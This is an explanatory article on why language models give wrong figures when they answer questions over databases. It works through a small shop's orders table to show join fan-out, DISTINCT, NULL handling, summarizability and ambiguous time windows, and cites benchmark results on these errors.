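# How language models give wrong numbers when answering questions over structured data

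## How a question about data becomes a number

People increasingly ask language models for figures about their own organisation, such as last month's sales or the number of active users. Because the model does not know these figures, a system around it computes them from structured data, meaning tables with named columns, such as those in a database or spreadsheet. The model then puts the result into a sentence. Most of these systems use text-to-SQL, which turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists AWS, Databricks and Snowflake among the data platforms that have adopted text-to-SQL.

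AI companies also use language models to answer questions about their own data. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a similar tool that works across 70,000 datasets, on a platform with more than 3,500 internal users. At 95% accuracy, about one answer in twenty is wrong, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a correct one.

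### Tables, keys and queries

PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page in the manual of that widely used open-source database, defines a table as a named collection of rows, each with the same set of named columns. Take a small shop that keeps its orders in a table named `orders`, with one row per order. On 10 March 2026 someone at the shop asks, "How many sales did we make last month?" The table holds six rows:

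| Order | Customer | Placed (UTC) | Status | Value | Order lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana | 31 January, 23:30 | completed | 40 | 1 |
| 102 | Ana | 5 February | completed | 60 | 2 |
| 103 | Ben | 14 February | refunded on 3 March | 50 | 1 |
| 104 | Cem | 28 February, 15:00 | completed | 30 | 3 |
| 105 | test account | 20 February | completed | 10 | 1 |
| 106 | Ben | 4 March | completed | 20 | 1 |

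UTC is the reference time that local time zones are offset from. The last column is the number of rows each order has in a second table, `order_lines`, which has one row for every product in an order. Each of those rows repeats the order number, which is a key, a value that identifies one row of `orders`. A database can use the key to join the two tables, matching rows in one with rows in the other, to answer questions that need both, such as which products Ana bought in February.

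A filter keeps only the rows that meet a condition. Aggregation combines many rows into one value by counting, summing, averaging or taking an extreme, and SQL has a function for each: PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* gives count, sum, avg, max and min as examples. A query for the shop's question needs one filter and two aggregates:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(value)
FROM orders
WHERE placed_at >= '2026-02-01'
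  AND placed_at <  '2026-03-01';
```

The `FROM` line names the table. The `WHERE` condition drops order 101, which falls in January, and order 106, which falls in March. `COUNT(*)` counts the four rows that remain, and `SUM(value)` adds 60, 50, 30 and 10. The result is 4 orders worth 150. The query uses the plainest reading of the question, in which every order is a sale and last month is calendar February in UTC.

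### From the question to the answer

Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, write the whole path as three functions. Query synthesis turns the user's request R into a query Q. Execution runs Q on the database and yields a table of results, T. Answer generation takes R and T together and produces the answer A in words:

syn(R) → Q  
exec(Q) → T  
gen(R, T) → A

In the shop example, Q is the query above, T is a one-row table containing 4 and 150, and A might be "You made 4 sales in February, worth 150." The language model writes Q and A, and the database computes T using exact arithmetic.

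Most of the decisions are made in the first step. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) describes how a typical system carries it out. The system builds a prompt from the question and the schema, a written description of the tables and their columns. If the schema is too long, the system includes only the relevant tables. The model then writes a reply, and the system extracts the SQL from it and tries it on a database to catch syntax errors and timeouts.

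While writing the query, the model has to decide what each word in the question refers to. "Sales" has to become rows of some table, and "last month" has to become two dates, which the model can work out only if it knows that today is 10 March. The schema often lacks the information needed to make these decisions. Renggli and colleagues give the example of a column that records whether a person is active with the letters T, F or S, for true, false and suspended. If the schema describes the column only as a single character, even a human expert could not write the right filter without looking at the data. The shop's data has the same problem, because a model that sees only the column name `status` cannot know that some orders were refunded.

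In a large company, even choosing the right table is hard. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who complained of many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others leave them out. Anthropic says the main difficulty for its own system is mapping a question to the right, up-to-date entities in the data, after which writing the SQL "becomes trivial".

Recent systems often repeat these steps. OpenAI's agent inspects its intermediate results, and if a query returns zero rows because of a bad join or filter, it investigates and tries again. This helps when a wrong result looks odd, but a wrong count of 4 for a small shop would look plausible.

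### When the model reads the table itself

*Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries* (2023) describes another method, table question answering, in which a model searches the table directly. Someone who pastes a spreadsheet into a chat window and asks for a total is using this method, unless the chatbot writes and runs code behind the scenes. Without a query to compute the answer, the model filters and counts the rows itself by generating text, and the rows have to fit into the amount of text it can take in at once.

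If a table's rows do not all fit in the prompt, a system may retrieve only those that most resemble the question. Biswal and colleagues tested such a set-up with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, giving it ten rows per question. It got none of the scored questions right. The questions were hard by design, since each needed outside knowledge or a judgement about text, and plain text-to-SQL got no more than 20% of them right. But the set-up was also part of the problem, because no model can count a thousand orders from ten rows.

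Mixed designs use SQL to shrink the table and a language model to produce the answer. *Towards Question Answering over Large Semi-structured Tables* (2025) uses the columns and conditions in a generated query to reduce the table, then has a language model read what remains. *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (2025) likewise uses its first query to fetch relevant rows and leaves the answer to later stages. Either system can miscount the rows even when it has selected the right ones.

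### Faithful answers and silent errors

The answer "4 sales, worth 150" depends on choices that someone else at the shop might reasonably make differently. Ben got his money back for order 103. Order 105 came from a test account. Order 101 was placed so close to midnight that the time zone determines its month. "Last month" can mean the past thirty days, and "sales" can mean products sold or revenue after refunds. Several of these readings give different numbers.

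Questions about data are often underspecified, meaning they have several reasonable readings that can give different answers. Gong and colleagues give the example of "What were the total sales last quarter?" in a database with one column for gross sales and another for net sales, where "total sales" could refer to either. Renggli and colleagues say that, for a given question and schema, several different queries may be equally likely to be what the person wanted, so there is often no single correct query.

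A faithful answer computes what the asker meant from the right records and reports the result correctly. Because faithfulness depends on the asker's intention, the same "4" can be faithful for a colleague who wants to know how many orders the website took but wrong for the accountant. Execution accuracy, the usual benchmark score, instead measures whether a query returns the same result as a reference query written in advance.

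A silent error is a wrong answer that comes with no error message or other sign of failure. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) contrasts it with a query that fails outright, which is safe for people who never read the SQL because they can see the error. To illustrate the danger, the paper cites an influential economics study, which reported that high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, which gave one year of high debt in one country the same weight as many such years in another. Once the data is corrected and every year has equal weight, growth in the high-debt countries comes to 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. Both rates are plausible, and a reader can't tell from the lower one how the study weighted the years.

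Such an error can be harder to spot in a chat message than on a dashboard. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, point out that a dashboard user can check a number against trend lines and related figures, while someone who receives one figure in a chat message has neither. Anthropic says the silent error is the failure that none of its safeguards fully catches.

Some authors define the term more narrowly. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) counts a "silent wrong answer" only when a question that has an answer gets a wrong number. By that definition, its system, QueryProof, gave none in 80 tasks. But it answered 12 ambiguous questions that called for a different response and 9 questions that the data could not answer. Under the wider definition, such an answer is also a silent error if it comes without a warning and misses what the asker meant.

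### Meaning, computation and report

A system can misinterpret the question, compute the result incorrectly, or misreport it. Suppose the shop's staff never count test orders as sales. If the system takes "sales" to mean all orders, it has misinterpreted the question, and the answer is wrong even if the query implements that reading correctly. If the system interprets "sales" correctly but writes SQL that doesn't exclude test orders, the error is in the computation. If the query returns the right count and total but the written answer gives the total as the number of sales, the error is in the report.

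*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives several examples of faulty computation, including a query that runs cleanly but groups rows by the wrong key, and an explanation that states the figure excludes trial accounts when the query included them. Xu and colleagues add joins in which rows on both sides have several matches, and empty cells that the query does not handle. For the last step, *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) found that only 47% of answers to single-number questions about Chicago crime records repeated the number exactly.

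It is not always clear whether an error is one of meaning or computation. When a SQL query is missing a filter, the model may have misinterpreted the question, or interpreted it correctly and written the query wrong. Only a record of how the system interpreted the question can distinguish the two.

In *GRIPS*, Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of a simple text-to-SQL system by where they first appeared. The system got 153 of 276 questions wrong on BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions over relational databases, and 484 of 1,958 wrong on TempTabQA-C, a benchmark of questions about athletes' records. In 64.7% of the BIRD failures and 53.9% of the TempTabQA-C failures, it had linked the question to the wrong field, value, filter, join or part of a table. In another 32.0% and 43.2%, respectively, it had found the relevant information but applied the wrong operation, such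 as the wrong aggregation or time condition. Only about 3% of failures on each benchmark came from a query that was empty, invalid or otherwise unusable. The study has no category for misreporting a query's result, because it took that result as the final answer.

### Why a query that runs proves little

A database checks a query before running it, but it can't check whether the query matches the user's question, because it never receives the question. PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* describes two of the checks it does make. The parser first uses fixed rules to test whether the text follows SQL grammar, without looking up what the database contains. A second process then works out which tables, functions and operators the query refers to. If the shop's system writes `ordrs` instead of `orders`, the database returns an error because no table has that name. If the system leaves out the condition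 that excludes test accounts, the query still runs because every name in it is valid.

A query can contain several errors and still run, as one of Gong and colleagues' examples shows. The question was how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank were women, and the right answer is 26. The generated query returned 0 because it looked for `jesenik` and `Female`, but the database has a different spelling of the place and the letter `F`. A zero might have made someone suspicious. But with both filters corrected, the query would have returned 23, which looks reasonable but is still wrong, because the query also matched client numbers with account numbers, which identify different things.

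For the same reason, a system that retries until its query runs fixes only the failures the database can detect. In the Chicago study, one agent's retry loop fixed all 160 queries that failed on the first attempt. But in every configuration tested, four to six questions per run still got a wrong result, mostly because the agent had interpreted an ambiguous question differently or used different query logic.

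In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 113 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark built on the commercial database Snowflake. The model's queries passed the syntax check 96.24% of the time but gave the right result 61.95% of the time.

Older figures suggest that the gap matters more as systems improve. *Reward Blindness* (2026) tabulates the errors on BIRD of four systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and counts the semantic errors, in which the query ran but returned the wrong result. For the weakest system, with an accuracy of 39%, 835 of 989 wrong queries (84%) were semantic errors. The share rose with accuracy across all four systems, reaching 490 of 497 (99%) for the best, which had an accuracy of 68%.

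## Counting, summing and averaging the wrong rows

An aggregate function works on whatever rows it receives, even if some are copies. The result is right only if the function receives one row for each thing the question is about.

### What one row stands for

The grain of a table is what one row represents. In the shop's `orders` table, each row is an order. If someone asks how many customers the shop has had and the model uses `COUNT(*)` on that table, the query returns 6, the number of orders. Only four customers appear in the table, and one of them is the test account.

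Averages depend on grain too. Suppose each order line has its own price, and the prices add up to the value of the order. February's 150 came from 4 orders with 7 lines between them, so the average order was worth 37.50 and the average line 21.43. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, describe a model that confused the two averages. Its query averaged order-line prices, while the reference query averaged order totals. Both queries returned the same number on the test database because the question was about a customer who had only ever bought one product at a time.

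A query can also filter at the wrong level, such as removing songs when the question is about users. Stanford's course page *LLMs and SQL* gives the example of finding users who don't listen to Taylor Swift. One query joins users to the songs they have played, then removes the rows for Taylor Swift songs. Someone who played both Taylor Swift and the Beatles stays in the results because their Beatles rows remain, so the query returns all four users in the example data. A query that finds everyone who has played Taylor Swift and excludes them returns only one user.

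### How a join repeats rows

Suppose the model takes "sales" to involve products and joins February's orders to their order lines:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(o.value)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.placed_at >= '2026-02-01'
  AND o.placed_at <  '2026-03-01';
```

The `JOIN` pairs each order with every one of its lines. The functions then work on these seven rows:

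| Row | Order | Order line | Value of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | first | 60 |
| 2 | 102 | second | 60 |
| 3 | 103 | first | 50 |
| 4 | 104 | first | 30 |
| 5 | 104 | second | 30 |
| 6 | 104 | third | 30 |
| 7 | 105 | first | 10 |

The count is now 7 instead of 4, and the total is 270 instead of 150. Order 102 contributes its 60 twice, and order 104 contributes its 30 three times. This repetition, called fan-out, happens whenever a join matches one row to several rows in another table.

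Fan-out affects some figures more than others. Duplicate rows do not change the largest and smallest order values, and they move the average only from 37.50 to 38.57, an error small enough to go unnoticed. A second join can multiply the duplicates. If Cem had paid for order 104 in two instalments, also joining a table of payments would turn its three rows into six.

Joins can also lose rows. An ordinary join drops any order that has no matching line, such as a gift voucher that the shop records only in `orders`. To keep such orders, the query needs a left join, which preserves unmatched rows from the first table. Zhu and Choi trained a model whose remaining errors included a query that used the wrong one of these two joins.

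The simplest fix is to remove the join, since the question needs nothing from `order_lines`. Unneeded tables do cause errors, as in the bank example from the previous section. That query reached the branch's district through the accounts table, but Gong and colleagues point out that it could have joined clients to districts directly.

If the question does need the order lines, the query can reduce them to one row per order before joining:

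```sql
WITH per_order AS (
  SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS line_count
  FROM order_lines
  GROUP BY order_id
)
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(o.value), SUM(p.line_count)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN per_order AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.placed_at >= '2026-02-01'
  AND o.placed_at <  '2026-03-01';
```

`GROUP BY` makes one group of lines for each order number, and `COUNT(*)` counts the lines in each group. Each order now has exactly one match, so the query returns 4 orders, a total of 150 and 7 order lines.

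### What DISTINCT repairs and what it breaks

Another common repair is `DISTINCT`, which makes a function ignore repeated values. On the seven joined rows, `COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)` returns 4, which is correct because each order has its own ID.

`DISTINCT` works for counting order numbers because each order has its own number, but `SUM(DISTINCT o.value)` can give the wrong total because different orders can have the same value. Here it returns the correct total, 150, only because no two February orders had the same value. If Cem's order had been worth 50, like Ben's, the true total would be 170, but `SUM(DISTINCT o.value)` would add 60, 50 and 10 and return 120.

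Leaving `DISTINCT` out of a count is a common mistake in training data. One BIRD question asks how many male users posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query joined tweets to users and counted the tweets, so a man with three popular tweets was counted three times. A model that Zhu and Choi trained on data with errors like this used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

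### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value as `NULL`. `COUNT(*)` counts every row, but `COUNT` with a column name counts only the rows where that column has a value. Suppose `orders` has a `refunded_at` column that holds a date for order 103 and `NULL` for the others. Over the whole table, `COUNT(*)` returns 6 and `COUNT(refunded_at)` returns 1.

`SUM` and `AVG` skip missing values too. Suppose a `discount` column holds 10 for order 102 and `NULL` for the other three February orders. `AVG(discount)` returns 10, the average among orders that had a discount. If `NULL` means the customer got no discount, the average across all four orders is 2.50.

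The error can be larger when a query does arithmetic on the column first. Subtracting `NULL` from a number gives `NULL`, so `SUM(value - discount)` skips three of the four orders and returns 50 instead of 140. A query can avoid this by replacing `NULL` with 0, but that is only correct if an empty cell means no discount. If it means nobody recorded the discount, the true total is unknown.

Some databases record a missing number as 0, which SQL treats as an ordinary value. Another BIRD question asks for the range of basketball players' body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A player with a recorded weight of 0 has an index of 0, which becomes the bottom of the range. Zhu and Choi corrected the reference query by keeping only players whose weight and height were above zero.

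### Averages, ratios and rankings

The average of several averages usually differs from the average of all the rows. The shop's average order was worth 40 in January, 37.50 in February and 20 in March. The mean of those three figures is 32.50, but the six orders total 210, an average of 35. Averaging the monthly figures gives January's single order as much weight as February's four orders combined. The public debt study in the previous section weighted countries in the same way.

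Ratios go wrong when the numerator and denominator count different things. The shop refunded one of its four February orders, or 25%. If the query divides refunded orders by joined rows, the rate becomes one in seven, or 14%. Zhu and Choi's trained model made a related mistake when it calculated an average price per item as `SUM(Price)/SUM(Amount)`, although `Price` was the price of a single unit. For one mug at 10 and four pens at 2 each, that formula gives 12 divided by 5, or 2.40. The customer paid 18 for the five items, so the correct average is 3.60.

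A query that ranks results can drop ties. Ana and Ben have each placed two orders, more than anyone else. A query for the best customer that sorts by number of orders and ends in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, and the database can return either unless the query also specifies how to break the tie. Chen and colleagues use the same mistake, in a query for the "top product", as their main example of SQL that runs but doesn't match what the user wanted. A correct query finds the highest count, then returns everyone who has it.

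Numbers stored as text sort character by character. The February values 60, 50, 30 and 10 would still sort correctly, because they all have two digits. But a new order worth 100 would sort between 10 and 30, so the query would still return 60 as the largest.

A model can also pick a function that happens to work on tidy data. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) includes a question about which year had the most motor races. Claude Opus 4.5 took the highest round number in each year instead of counting the races. The two numbers match only if the year's rounds are numbered from 1 without a gap.

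### When totals can be added up

Statisticians and database researchers have studied these problems for decades under the name summarizability, which means that totals for small groups can be correctly combined into totals for larger ones. *Summarizability in OLAP and Statistical Data Bases* (Lenz and Shoshani, 1997) gives three conditions for it. Let S be all the rows that belong in the total, G₁ to Gₖ the groups, and v(r) the number to be added for row r.

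1. The groups are disjoint, so no row is in two of them: Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.
2. The groups are complete, so every row is in one of them: G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₖ = S.
3. The number is of a kind that the chosen function can combine along the chosen dimension, such as time or place.

The first two conditions guarantee that the group totals add up to the overall total:

Σᵢ Σ_{r∈Gᵢ} v(r) = Σ_{r∈S} v(r)

Monthly customer counts fail the first condition. The shop had one customer in January, four in February and one in March, which adds up to six. But Ana bought in both January and February, and Ben in both February and March, so the shop had only four different customers. The second condition fails if Cem's record has no country and a query joins orders to a list of countries. February's totals by country then add up to 120, because Cem's 30 belongs to none of them.

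The third condition depends on what the number measures. Lenz and Shoshani distinguish flows, which build up over a period, from stocks, which describe a level at one moment, and from values per unit, such as prices:

| Kind of number | Example | Add up over time? | Add up across branches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | value of orders | yes | yes |
| Stock | mugs on the shelf, account balance | no | yes |
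| Value per unit | price of a mug | no | no |

Suppose the shop counts its mugs at the end of each week in February and finds 40, 35, 30 and 25. The sum is 130, but the shop never had more than 40 mugs at any count. Likewise, an account that holds 1,000 every day in February does not hold 28,000 at the end of the month. The average mug count of 32.50 and the closing count of 25 are both meaningful, and it is fine to add the mugs in two branches on the same day.

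Lenz and Thalheim (2009), in *A Formal Framework of Aggregation*, say that SQL's aggregate functions are applicable when the data has no null values and the calculation respects disjointness and completeness. A database does not enforce these conditions when it runs a query. Niemi, Niinimäki and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting summarizability in OLAP*, reported that commercial systems still could not automatically identify potential problems with totals, and that this hindered self-service analytics.

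*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) checks part of the third condition. It is built from tables published by the Dutch statistics office, with a description of what each column measures and in which unit. A query counts as wrong if it combines percentages of two different measures, or a weight with an amount of money. But none of the test questions ask for such a combination, so the results do not show how models respond when a user requests a meaningless total.

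One of its questions also shows how to handle a stock. It asks for the average number of pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004. The reference query averages the two yearly figures and returns 13,755. Adding them would give 27,510 and double-count every pupil who attended in both years.

### Experts make the same mistakes

People who write SQL for a living make these mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited the reference queries of BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow and found several of the errors described above, even though experts had already reviewed BIRD's queries.

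One of BIRD's databases describes a student club, and its budget table can have several rows for the same event. The reference queries for three questions about event budgets did not add up those rows. Suppose a dinner has one budget row of 300 for food and another of 200 for the venue, while a picnic has a single row of 400. A query that looks for the largest row returns the picnic, although the dinner's total budget is 500.

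Four reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow had fan-out errors. They did not remove the repeated rows produced by joins or by `FLATTEN`, a Snowflake function that turns a list inside one cell into separate rows.

The clearest case of sorting text is a question about which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted a text column of lap times, although the same table also gives each time in milliseconds as a number. As text, 11:00.365 comes before 2:05.000 because 1 comes before 2, so a sort from slowest to fastest ranks the eleven-minute lap below the two-minute one. No lap in BIRD's data exposed the error, so the auditors added an invented lap of 11:00.365 to the database and rewrote the query to convert minutes and seconds into milliseconds before sorting. Their version still ends in `LIMIT 1`, so it would return only one driver if two tied for the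 slowest time.

Models and experts sometimes make the same mistake on the same question. In a sample of 100 BIRD questions, Jin and Zhu found at least five where the reference query lacked `DISTINCT` inside a count. SFT CodeS-15B, an older text-to-SQL system, also left it out on two of those five. The benchmark scored both answers as correct until Jin and Zhu fixed the reference queries.

### How often current models aggregate wrongly

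Few studies report aggregation errors separately. For example, *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) sorts the BIRD failures of six models into misreadings of the database (41.3%), misreadings of the question (24.8%) and failures to turn a correct understanding into SQL (33.9%). An aggregation error such as a missing `DISTINCT` could fall into any of these categories.

Lageweg and colleagues do count them separately. They tested four models on the English part of their benchmark, first giving each model the right tables and then making it work with tables found by a search system. The figures below are the share of queries without syntax errors that used the wrong aggregation:

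| Test | GPT 6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.8-27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tables given, all questions | 4.6% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 19.9% |
| Tables found by search: sums | 13% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Tables found by search: averages | 3% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tables found by search: values from several tables | 61% | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| Tables found by search: aggregates over several tables | 81% | 75% | 77% | 60% |

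The last row covers only 19 questions, but simple sums and averages rarely go wrong, while questions that need more than one table usually do. Many of these errors seem to come from choosing the wrong tables. With tables found by search, GPT 6 Sol used the wrong aggregation in 61 queries, about a fifth of those without syntax errors, and 50 of the 61 were on questions that needed several tables. When it was given the right tables, its overall rate of this error was under 5%.

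Choosing the right data does not guarantee the right number. Across all the models and both languages, 24% of the working queries that referred to exactly the right measures and categories did not return exactly the right numbers. Lageweg and colleagues note that their measure of data selection ignores mistakes in aggregation and range filters, so either could be responsible.

Zhu and Choi's results suggest that models can learn most of the mechanics of aggregation. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 2,500 BIRD training examples they had corrected. It then scored between 91% and 94% on two corrected versions of a BIRD test set, about the same as human experts. Of the 64 failures that remained across the two versions, they classed only 5 as errors in joins, output columns or aggregation. In another 15, the question didn't specify which rows to include, or how to treat ties and repeats.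 One question was about football players who prefer their left foot and have at least one record of a low work rate. The reference query required both facts to be in the same record, while the model's query also allowed them to come from different records of the same player.

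## Choosing the wrong time window

A query can count and add its rows correctly and still cover the wrong dates. To answer "How many sales did we make last month?", a model needs a time window: an exact start, an exact end and the date column they apply to. The phrase "last month" leaves all of these open. On 10 March, the shop's table gives these results for four windows:

| Window | Orders included | Count | Value |
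|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar February in UTC | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 4 | 150 |
| The same, with the end date read as midnight | 102, 103, 105 | 3 | 120 |
| The past 30 days | 103, 104, 105, 106 | 4 | 110 |
| Calendar February, one hour ahead of UTC | 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 | 5 | 190 |

The second window is a mistake, but the other three are reasonable readings, and two of them happen to give the same count.

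### The date taken as today

A model can't work out today's date from its training data. The system has to supply the date, or the query has to read it from the database's clock. If the model assumed it was still 2025, its query would cover February 2025 and find no orders.

If the data is old, a model can choose the wrong time window even when it knows today's date. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 100 questions about a sample retail database that ends on 31 December 2009. When the models had only the schema, they interpreted phrases such as "last quarter" relative to the real date, and their queries returned nothing. Giving them a short document that described the data and set its current date to 31 December 2009 fixed this. The study comes from Cube, which sells software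 for defining metrics, and it does not count the date failures separately.

A slightly out-of-date table is more dangerous than an empty result, which at least looks suspicious. If the shop's reporting copy stopped updating on 21 February, a query for calendar February would return 3 orders worth 120, with no sign that a week was missing. Treating the newest record's date as today's date can also select the wrong period. If the copy stopped on 28 February, "last month" would mean January, and the answer would be 1 order worth 40.

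Some benchmarks avoid the problem by stating the date. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) adds lines such as "Today's date: 2021-04-10" to some of its tasks. *ProSPy* (2026), a text-to-SQL system, gives the model a current time and tells it to convert phrases like "last month" into fixed dates. Anyone who reads the query can then see which period it covers. But if the shop saves that query and reruns it in April, it will still return February's sales.

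### Calendar months, rolling periods and fiscal years

Even when a model knows today's date, a "month" can have different lengths and starting points. The past 30 days run from 8 February to 10 March, so they leave out Ana's order of 5 February and include Ben's of 4 March. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes a similar problem with "last year", which could depend on the current date, the fiscal year or the dates in the data. Other phrases, such as "recent transactions", an example from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), don't suggest a length at all.

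Even a phrase that names a year can be unclear. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which re-examines a benchmark for AI agents that build data pipelines, describes a task of counting each football team's wins in "the 2010 season". European seasons run across two calendar years, so the phrase could mean the season that ended in 2010, the season that started in 2010, or the calendar year. The agent chose the season that ended in 2010, and only about 40% of its values matched the reference. With the season that started in 2010, all the values matched.

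Companies can also start their financial year in any month. If the shop's year starts on 1 February, its current quarter runs from February to April and has 5 orders worth 170 so far. The calendar quarter, which starts in January, has 6 orders worth 210.

Fiscal years also caused errors in *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026). The paper tested AI agents on 500 questions, each about a single figure for a listed company, and gave them tools to search a financial database. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, got 46 questions wrong, 29 of them (63%) because it looked up the wrong period. Across all the set-ups the paper analysed, wrong periods accounted for 43% of errors. Some of these period errors were unrelated to fiscal years, such as asking for an annual figure that the database stored under the fourth quarter. But the best agent's accuracy was about 95% for companies whose fiscal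 year ends in December, compared with 78.6% on 42 questions about companies with a September year-end and 64.7% on 17 questions about companies with a March year-end.

Part of the problem was that the database labelled each financial year by the calendar year in which it started, so April 2022 to March 2023 was 2022. The agent assumed the label was the year in which it ended, so it asked for 2023 and got figures for April 2023 to March 2024. Kim and Huang, who work for the company that runs the database, suggest that documenting such conventions could prevent most of the remaining errors. The March figure is imprecise because it is based on so few questions, but the labelling problem would affect any model that had to guess the convention.

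### The last day of the month

A common way to write the February window looks correct:

```sql
WHERE placed_at BETWEEN '2026-02-01' AND '2026-02-28'
```

`BETWEEN` includes both ends, but `placed_at` holds a time as well as a date, so the database reads `'2026-02-28'` as midnight at the start of that day. Cem placed order 104 at 15:00 that day, so the query leaves it out and returns 3 orders worth 120. The same condition would work if the column held only dates.

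Jin and Zhu found this mistake in four of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow reference queries they audited. Those queries used the Snowflake function `TO_TIMESTAMP`, which turns a date into midnight at the start of that day, so they left out everything later on the final day. Losing one day matters more in a shorter window, since it removes about 0.3% of a year but 3.6% of February. A query for a single day, with the same date at both ends, would return only orders placed exactly at midnight.

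The usual repair is a half-open interval, which includes its start and excludes its end. For a start t₀ and an end t₁, a time t falls inside the window when:

t₀ ≤ t < t₁

For February, t₀ is midnight on 1 February and t₁ is midnight on 1 March, as in the shop's first query. This form works whether the column holds dates or exact times, and it doesn't depend on how many days February has. Consecutive months have no gaps or overlaps, so their totals can be added up. Other repairs are less reliable. Ending the window at 23:59:59 can miss an order placed during the final second if the database stores fractions of a second. Using `BETWEEN` with 1 March as the end counts an order placed exactly at midnight on 1 March in both months.

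Age calculations can produce a related error. Jin and Zhu list nine BIRD questions about medical patients for which the benchmark supplied an inaccurate age formula. The formula subtracts the year of birth from the current year, which adds a year to the age of anyone whose birthday is still to come. On 10 March 2026, a patient born on 20 December 1990 is 35, but the formula gives 36, so a query for patients over 35 would wrongly include this patient.

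### Time zones

Ana placed order 101 at 23:30 UTC on 31 January. In Berlin, which is one hour ahead of UTC in winter, it was already 00:30 on 1 February. If the shop is in Berlin and uses local time, its February window is:

```sql
WHERE placed_at >= '2026-01-31 23:00'
  AND placed_at <  '2026-02-28 23:00'
```

The query now returns 5 orders worth 190. These timestamps show only when each order happened, so a model can't determine from them whether the shop reports in UTC or local time.

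Adding one hour to every timestamp would fix February but not the whole year. Berlin's clocks go forward on 29 March 2026, so March ends at 22:00 UTC. Having the database convert each timestamp using the name of the zone is safer, because it can then apply the right offset for the date.

The way a database stores times can also cause errors. *Self-Refining Prompt Induction for Streaming Text-to-SQL* (2026), which covers queries over continuously arriving data, reports failures when queries mixed timestamps that follow a local time zone with timestamps that have none. Its system added a prompt rule requiring the model to convert one kind to the other before using both in the same calculation, and to keep the meaning of the time the user requested.

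### Which date the window applies to

An order can have several dates, such as when the customer placed it, paid for it and received it. Suppose the shop ships only on weekdays. Order 101 was placed on Saturday 31 January 2026 and order 104 on Saturday 28 February, so each ships the following Monday, in the next month. If the other February orders shipped in the month they were placed, a February count by shipping date includes order 101 but not 104, for a total of 4 orders worth 160.

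Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, show how much the choice of time window can matter. They simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and gave 14 models tasks using its database. One task was to measure how much money the company had withheld from merchants and for how long, in dollar-days. For example, withholding $100 for three days adds 300 dollar-days. Only 9 of 47 completed runs passed.

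GPT-6 Astra passed by using the date of each payment, and its lower estimate was about 192.1 million dollar-days. Claude Opus 5.5 used the date each payment cleared the bank and got 206.1 million, 7.3% more. Both models reported the same year-end balance and total paid to merchants, so someone who checked only those figures would have missed the difference. Opus did state that it had ignored the payment dates.

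A forecast also has at least two dates, the date it was announced and the period it covers. In one question, Kim and Huang asked for the lowest revenue that the software company Domo expected for a particular quarter, according to its March 2021 announcement. The answer was $56.5 million. A common mistake was to search by the quarter instead of the announcement date, which returned $60 million from a later announcement.

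Column names alone may not show which date column a query should use. *TraceSQL* (2026), a method for checking generated queries, has separate checks for whether a database's documentation distinguishes similar date columns, explains its time zones, and shows when records take effect or expire.

### Records that cover a period

Some records have a start and an end rather than a single date. Suppose a membership runs from 20 January to 10 February. It belongs in a count of people who were members at any time in February, but not in a count of people who joined in February or were still members at the end of the month. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard list of 13 ways two periods can relate, such as one containing the other or ending when the other begins. A question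 about "members in February" is ambiguous about which of these relations should count.

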